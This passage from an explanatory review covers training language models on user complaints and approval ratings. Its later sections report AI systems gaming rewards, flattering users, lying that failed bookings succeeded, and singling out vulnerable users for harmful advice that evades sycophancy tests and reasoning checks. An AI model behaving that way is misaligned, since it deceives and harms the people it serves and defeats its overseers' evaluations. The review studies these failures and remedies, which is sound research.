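In the version with GPT-4o's answers, the two datasets also differ in their rejected answers. WildFeedback's come from the older ChatGPT models that WildChat's users talked to, so training on its pairs partly teaches a preference for a newer model. In UltraFeedback's regenerated pairs, GPT-4o wrote both answers, so they are probably closer in quality. This difference can't explain all of WildFeedback's lead, because the lead was larger in the on-policy version, where the same small model wrote both answers.

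### A test made from the same complaints

The team also built a test of 540 tasks from WildChat conversations with users who were not in the training data. GPT-4o compares two models' answers, using a summary of the user's wishes as a checklist. On a sample of 200 conversations, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 57% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 63% of the time.

Llama 3 trained on the GPT-4o version of WildFeedback beat Llama 3 trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of tasks and lost in 38.8%. With 540 tasks, the margin of error on that 6.7-point difference is about 8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When GPT-4o used the checklist, the WildFeedback model won 50.8%.

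This test favours WildFeedback because the training pairs and the checklists both come from complaints by WildChat users, as summarised by GPT-4o. The team also sorted the tasks into 70 groups and kept those with the most typical wishes in each, which training is most likely to teach. The test is sensible for a company that wants to please more users like these, but it is weaker evidence of whether complaints make a model better in general.

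### One recipe, both datasets

In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on WildFeedback and UltraFeedback with nearly the same recipe. The rejected answers were ones that drew a user's complaint in WildFeedback or that GPT-4 had marked down in UltraFeedback. The model in training wrote new preferred answers in each round. On WildFeedback, it also saw the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. The table shows scores after two rounds.

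| Training | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 48.7 | 55.1 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Complaints from WildFeedback | 51.7 | 58.3 | 42.7 | 44.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.3 | 59.3 | 37.1 | 47.4 |

Complaints did better for the smaller model and UltraFeedback for the larger one, so neither dataset has a clear advantage here.

Wang and colleagues also tried hiding the complaint from the model when it wrote the preferred answer, and report that this made little difference. They conclude that the benefit comes from using answers that disappointed real users as the rejected ones, but this doesn't follow, because UltraFeedback's rejected answers worked about as well and involved no users. In both datasets, the rejected answers come mostly from older models, and learning to avoid those models' habits may be enough to produce the gain. A useful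 control would be to reject old ChatGPT answers that nobody had complained about.

### When the complaint makes training worse

Liu and colleagues tested what the complaint adds. They had GPT-4o-mini write three sets of 20,000 answers:

- fresh answers to random prompts
- fresh answers to prompts whose original answer had drawn a complaint
- rewrites of those original answers, using the complaint

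They then used SFT to train two 7-billion-parameter models on each set. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench and on 500 WildBench tasks. These are the scores for training on WildChat prompts, averaged over five runs:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Fresh answers, random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
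| Fresh answers, prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on rewrites worked best on MT-Bench, whose questions are short, and worst on WildBench, whose tasks are long and detailed. Mistral scored about 20 points lower on WildBench when trained on rewrites than when trained on fresh answers to the same kind of prompt. Vicuna ended up worse than before training.

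The pattern was weaker with prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Rewrites lowered Mistral's WildBench score from 49.0 to 41.5 and raised MT-Bench scores only for Vicuna. Liu and colleagues cite the statistical significance of their MT-Bench differences as support for using complaints. All eight differences are significant, but three are losses, all with Mistral.

They suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes makes a model follow explicit instructions less closely, which would hurt on WildBench.

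The design of the experiment may also have affected the result. GPT-4o-mini wrote the fresh answers from scratch, but for the rewrites it started from an old and often weak answer and may have kept some of that answer's faults. The comparison therefore combines the effect of the complaint with the effect of starting from a weak answer.

An existing reward model also compared the rewrites with the fresh answers. Given only the original request, it rated the rewrite higher in 19% of cases from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 9% from WildChat. When it was also given the complaint, those figures rose to 48% and 44%. So the rewrites did respond to the complaints, but the reward model still rated them higher in fewer than half of cases.

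### Do judges miss the improvement?

In their 2026 paper on user feedback, Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that complaints are useful but that judge models fail to detect their usefulness. They had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise real answers with and without the user's complaint. Both revisions started from the same original answer, so this comparison isolates the complaint's effect better than Liu and colleagues' does. They gave the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the complaint when it checked whether a revision had fixed the problem, but not when it chose between the two revisions.

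| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fixed without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Problem fixed with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the complaint | 33% | 35% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without it | 55% | 52% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the complaint when only that one fixed the problem | 34% of 215 cases | 54% of 274 cases |

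The judge chose the revision that fixed fewer problems more often than the other one. If it had detected no difference, it would have chosen the two about equally often.

A real complaint can be mistaken, so the team also ran an experiment with known errors. Gemini 3 Flash planted an error in each of OpenAI's o3 model's answers to Arena-Hard's 500 hard prompts, in four ways:

- swapping a cause and its effect
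- deleting a crucial detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to inactive accounts
- replacing a name, number or software library with a wrong one
- reversing a piece of logic, such as "true" and "false"

It also wrote three short complaints about each error. One explained how to fix it, one only pointed to the problem, and one just said that the answer was wrong. People checked 64 of the altered answers and agreed that 92% were now invalid. The method worked on only 59% of 32 creative writing answers, where errors are harder to define, so the main results leave out creative writing.

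| Complaint the model received | Large model fixed the error | Small model fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| "You're wrong" | 90% | 60% |
| What the problem is | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

The paper's text gives 43% and 78% for the first and last figures in the small model's column. Even the bluntest complaint helped a little, which is encouraging because real users often don't explain what went wrong.

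When the judge compared an original answer with a nearly identical one containing a planted error, it chose the original 97% to 99% of the time. But when it compared two revisions, which differ in many other ways, it often missed an error that only one of them had fixed. According to a model that sorted the changes, revisions made without a complaint more often altered tone, length or layout. The judge seems to have rewarded those changes and overlooked the error.

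Models also seem to be worse at judging answers they can't correct themselves. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of the small model's revisions, only one of which had fixed the planted error. It chose correctly in 88% of pairs when it could fix the error unaided, but in 72% when it had needed the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that user feedback therefore contains information that a model can't supply by judging and improving its own answers.

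### How far does the reply go?

The experiment with planted errors is good evidence that judges can miss a real correction. The results on real complaints are weaker evidence, because the judge and a human annotator agreed poorly on which of those problems were fixed (kappa of 0.24).

Such mistakes matter most in the cases where only one revision seems to have worked. Suppose both revisions fixed the problem in all 1,000 conversations, but the judge wrongly failed one revision in ten at random. It would report 90 conversations in which only the revision made with the complaint succeeded. Preferring the other revision in those conversations would not be an error, so the 34% figure may make the judge look worse than it was.

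Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models. They expect their findings to hold in training too, but using a complaint to fix one answer is easier than learning from it how to answer other people. Biased judging might explain part of Mistral's drop on WildBench, for instance if training on rewrites made its answers plainer, but it doesn't explain why the reward model in the earlier study failed to prefer the rewrites even when it could see the complaint.

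The two teams also used different complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question. The earlier study did not filter them this way, so its models may have learned some users' personal wishes as general rules. Repeating the training experiment with filtered complaints and human graders would test both explanations.

### Prompts or judgements?

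Chat logs give developers real requests and evidence of what users thought of the answers. Most comparisons with synthetic data change both at once, but a few experiments change only one. In the table, RLHI is Jin and colleagues' method, which rewrites answers using users' follow-ups.

| Experiment | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, random prompts | The prompts came from WildChat instead of LMSYS-Chat-1M | On WildBench, Mistral scored 56.2 instead of 49.0, and Vicuna hardly changed |
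| Liu and colleagues, fresh answers | The prompts had led to complaints | No gain on WildBench, mixed results on MT-Bench |
| RLHI | The model saw the user's complaint and its own first attempt | About 6 points more on a test based on WildChat users, about 1 point or less on standard benchmarks |
| *WildReward* | The reward model learned from users' reactions instead of ordinary preference pairs | Average of 62.6 instead of 60.4 on six benchmarks |

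The first row suggests that the source of the prompts can matter a great deal, at least when the test comes from the same source, as it does here because WildBench's tasks are WildChat requests. None of these experiments includes model-written prompts, so they can't show how much real prompts add.

*WildReward* comes closest to isolating the effect of users' judgements. Its reward model learned from 186,000 user reactions in WildChat. Llama-3.1-8B then wrote eight answers during training to each of 20,000 prompts from a separate instruction collection, and the reward model picked the best and worst. A second Llama was trained the same way, but with ArmoRM as the reward model. The Llama trained with *WildReward*'s model scored higher on Arena-Hard (63.5 against 57.7) and AlpacaEval (41.3 against 37.9), but slightly lower on MMLU-Pro.

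This is the best evidence for users' judgements, but the two reward models also started from different language models. *WildReward* uses Qwen3, which is newer than the Llama 3 model behind ArmoRM, and that difference alone could explain the lead. A fairer test would also train Qwen3 on UltraFeedback's pairs.

The 8-billion-parameter version of the reward model predicted users' votes on Chatbot Arena correctly 62.5% of the time, in the middle of the 59.2% to 64.6% range for eight conventional reward models. It beat all eight at choosing correct answers to questions with a checkable solution. The advantage of training on users' reactions may therefore come more from learning to recognize mistakes than from learning what users like.

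The reward model also improved when the same number of reactions came from ten times as many users. More users bring more varied judgements and more varied requests, so either or both could explain the improvement.

The training procedure made a bigger difference than the source of the labels. With the same reward model, Llama's average rose only from 58.1 to 58.6 when it generated its answers before training began, but reached 62.6 when it generated them during training. A developer with a limited budget might gain more from generating answers during training than from replacing synthetic labels with users' reactions.

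None of these studies compares training a model on the preferences of the users who wrote the prompts with training it on a judge model's preferences for the same pairs of answers. Lee and colleagues at Google made that comparison with paid annotators instead of users, and found little difference in helpfulness.

### Sharing the labels between people and models

A developer can also use cheap labels for easy comparisons and better ones for hard comparisons. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) score answers with a fast reward model trained on human preferences, and use a slower, more expensive judge model when its scores are uncertain. They argue that reward models are easy to exploit and handle unfamiliar requests badly, and that strong judges that reason before deciding handle them better.

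The same idea could be used to choose which pairs people label. In one test of *WildReward*, the reward model was 87% accurate on the half of the comparisons where its two scores differed most. It was about 78% accurate overall, so its accuracy on the other half must have been around 70%. If people labelled only that less accurate half, human labelling would cost about 50% less.

This works only if the judge model tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. A judge that confidently prefers a polished answer with an error would never trigger a request for help. Users' complaints could help by pointing to errors that the judge would miss.

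Human annotators don't have to be given the hardest cases. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, annotators gave priority to pairs of answers with an objective and uncontroversial difference, and discarded a pair if they couldn't tell which answer was better. They could check whether an answer was correct using search engines and models such as GPT-4o and Claude, so some of the human labels rely on model output.

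That is a reasonable way to get accurate labels on factual questions. But it would probably discard the landlord letters, because an annotator who doesn't know how the tenant gets on with the landlord can't say which letter is better. The user who asked has the most to add in those cases.

Models can also correct users' labels. *WildReward* used a model to look for complaints about justified refusals, and changed 572 labels in a dataset of 186,000. For the smaller of its two reward models, this raised accuracy in preferring refusals when requests were harmful from 29% to 90%. However, it lowered accuracy on harmless requests that deserved a normal answer from 97% to 72%.

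## What goes wrong when a model is optimised for user approval?

A thumbs up shows that a user liked an answer, which usually means the answer helped. But people also like some answers that don't help them, and training on approval makes those more common too. The best-known result is sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with them when they are wrong.

### How training widens a small gap

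Suppose people ask a model to check a plan that contains a mistake. The model points out the mistake in 80% of its answers and approves the plan in the other 20%. The users can't see the mistake, so they give a thumbs up to 70% of the approving answers but only 50% of the corrections.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what reinforcement learning does in such a case. They use the exact solution from which DPO is derived, where training multiplies each answer's probability by a number that grows exponentially with its reward. If every approving answer scores $\Delta$ higher than every correction, then

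$$\text{odds of approval after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{k\Delta}$$

where $k$ is the strength of the training, equal to $1/\beta$ in the DPO formula. With $\Delta$ set to 1, the example develops like this:

| Training strength $k$ | Answers that approve the faulty plan | Thumbs-up rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 54% | 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 58% | 60% |
| 2 | 65% | 63% | 35% |
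| 3 | 83% | 67% | 17% |

A developer who watched only the thumbs would see steady improvement.

The effect occurs only if the starting model sometimes approves faulty plans, because otherwise training has no such answers to reinforce. A majority of votes for agreement is also not enough. Suppose an approving answer beats each of nine ordinary corrections 60% of the time but loses to one excellent correction 99% of the time. It wins 54% of its comparisons on average, yet a Bradley-Terry reward model would give the corrections a slightly higher average score than the approving answer, because the one heavy loss outweighs the nine narrow wins.

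Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Optimising for the reward, by picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample, made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

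### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Earlier that month, Meta's tuning of Llama 4 Maverick for Arena votes had misled leaderboard readers, but OpenAI's update reached people who were asking for personal advice.

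OpenAI added new instructions to the model late on Sunday 27 April and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, gives more detail. The update combined several changes, including some involving user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

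The company called this an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment that removes only the reward based on users' thumbs ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that reward.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests before release, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison (an A/B test) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

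The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when the A/B results are good. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates.

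### What has reached the courts

Sycophancy has since become the subject of lawsuits, which concern OpenAI's models more broadly than this one update. Seven suits were filed in California in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, according to *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a summary on the Japanese site 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reports that an earlier case, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, takes the issue before a jury.

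In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, and a California court process now combines many of the private cases.

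These are allegations. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, from late 2026, describes families who don't yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible. Even a verdict against OpenAI might not show how much training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, since a model can be sycophantic for other reasons.

### Training on hearts at Meta

Unlike OpenAI, Meta has published a live experiment that changes only the weight given to user approval. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can add a heart, called a "love" reaction, to an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million answers to predict which would get this reaction. Only about 0.1% of answers do, so the team raised the share of such answers in the training data to 10%.

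They then trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, but the weight of the love reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each copy answered at least a million prompts in the live test.

| | No love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
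| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is real but amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues say the models gained hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. That score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, so the loss for users may have been smaller.

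The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training therefore pushed the models towards ending conversations. Their answers contained about half as many follow-up questions, and when one user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained model responded with repeated goodbyes.

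Most of the other changes were in tone. The answers became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual chat. The love reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so it did little to keep the chat model accurate.

The reward model still predicted hearts very well, as Meta designed it to. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. A reward model can therefore predict approval accurately and still be a bad target for training.

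### Manipulating the few who allow it

Meta's experiment measured averages over all users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* whether a model could learn to treat a vulnerable minority differently. They used simulated users, partly for ethical reasons.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to be safe. Another language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The best sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these with KTO, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They used four situations, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

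- **Therapy:** users wanted approval for habits such as gambling, drinking or theft, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the risks.
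- **Politics:** the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

In the first version of the therapy test, every user rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits. The researchers then made most users reward sound advice instead. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise these users from their profiles and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving the other 98% suitable advice.

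The profiles may have made vulnerable users too easy to identify, because they described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. So Williams and colleagues tried a version in which half the users were vulnerable and the only clue was a favourite colour, red or blue. The model learned to tell the two groups apart even faster. When the opening messages gave no clue, the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

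A more serious objection is that the researchers designed their simulated users to reward harm, and that some of the situations were unrealistic. Williams and colleagues accept this, but reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to reward bad answers. That seems plausible, since users in public chat logs sometimes praise models for answering harmful requests. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. The simulated-user experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

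Feedback from users carries a particular risk of targeting, in which a model learns to use different tricks on different users. A model normally has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But it may have a lot of information about a user, especially if it has a memory of past conversations.

### Do synthetic labels avoid the fault?

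Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from written rules or other models, which might avoid people's preference for agreement. They also suspect, but didn't test, that labels favour sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt chooses the answer, because that person shares any mistaken beliefs in the prompt.

People have some preference for flattering answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed crowdworkers' choices in Anthropic's data on helpful answers. Other things being equal, the crowdworkers somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, but they also favoured truthful ones.

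Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user isn't sycophantic when the user is right. They had a model grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claims warranted agreement. Each figure in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

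| | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena's users | Community Alignment's participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Crowdworkers and Arena users favoured agreement about equally overall, so paying people to judge answers doesn't remove the problem. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. Arena's +23.4 on invalid moral claims is the worrying figure, as when a user wants to hear that they were right in a quarrel. But it may rest on little more than 100 comparisons, so the true gap could be much smaller.

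Model judges can also favour sycophantic answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a judge do this. Claude Opus then wrote grading instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

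The team trained copies of a small Llama model, using a judge's scores as the reward. For each of 20 values, one judge emphasised the value and another emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the first kind of judge agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the second kind and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The first kind led to more inappropriate agreement than the second for all 20 values, and the average gap between them grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points at the end.

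That effect is small, even though the researchers chose the values to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions. So synthetic labels don't automatically avoid sycophancy, but a developer can remove a line that rewards it from the judge's instructions, which isn't possible with the tastes of millions of users. Neither part of the study compares users with a model judge on the same pairs of answers, so we can't tell from it which rewards flattery more.

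### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

**Giving approval a small weight** is best supported by evidence from a real product. In Meta's test, lowering the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 cut the loss of helpfulness from about 16% to 5%. The model still said "bye" nearly three times as often as before, but the researchers no longer saw it repeat itself. GPT-4o's training also mixed several rewards, so mixing rewards doesn't make training safe by itself. Developers need to test the final combination as well as each part. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer scores well for helpfulness, but they haven't tried it.

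**Penalising agreement** is more direct. Shapira and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. In the example of the faulty plan, a penalty of 1 would cancel the extra reward for approval and hold the share of approving answers at 20%, but it would not reduce the flattery already present before training. The researchers prove that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. The penalty depends on software that can detect agreement with a false belief, and agreement is often only implied. Training may also produce agreeing answers that the software misses.

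**Filtering the training data** has had mixed results. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking test, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and politics tests, the model could still become harmful by training on borderline conversations that the filter let through. Meta tried to filter out hearts that discouraged justified refusals and saw only a marginal improvement. The filter in RLHI made a large difference to benchmark scores, but those scores don't measure flattery.

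**Adding safety data** helped little in the same simulations, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved the models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer could easily have concluded that it worked.

**Waiting for delayed outcomes** is the remedy OpenAI emphasised in its first account, where it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither of its accounts reports a result. Han and colleagues found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI a week or two later, but warn that long-term outcomes are hard to predict from individual answers. When Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, the training became unstable.

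Continued use may also be the wrong outcome to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Science* that links sycophantic AI to dependence, and dependent users keep coming back. It would be better to reward advice that worked, but chat companies seldom learn whether it did.

OpenAI also promised more personalisation, which could make the problem worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of an invented user just before that user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user had little effect.

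Testing for sycophancy before release is clearly worthwhile, because OpenAI had no such test when it approved the April update. But a general test can miss behaviour aimed at only some users. The models that Williams and colleagues had trained to manipulate users often scored about the same on public sycophancy tests as they had before that training, and any difference disappeared when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The models' written reasoning was not a reliable check either, because it almost always presented the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

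Judge models did recognise the open encouragement in the therapy test when they saw the model's answers to the kind of users it had trained on. A company could look for such answers by replaying recent conversations through a new model, as OpenAI does for other kinds of misbehaviour. It would have to examine vulnerable groups separately. If 2% of users were vulnerable, a sample of 10,000 would include about 200 of them, and even if the model harmed all 200, the overall rate of harmful conversations would rise by only two percentage points.
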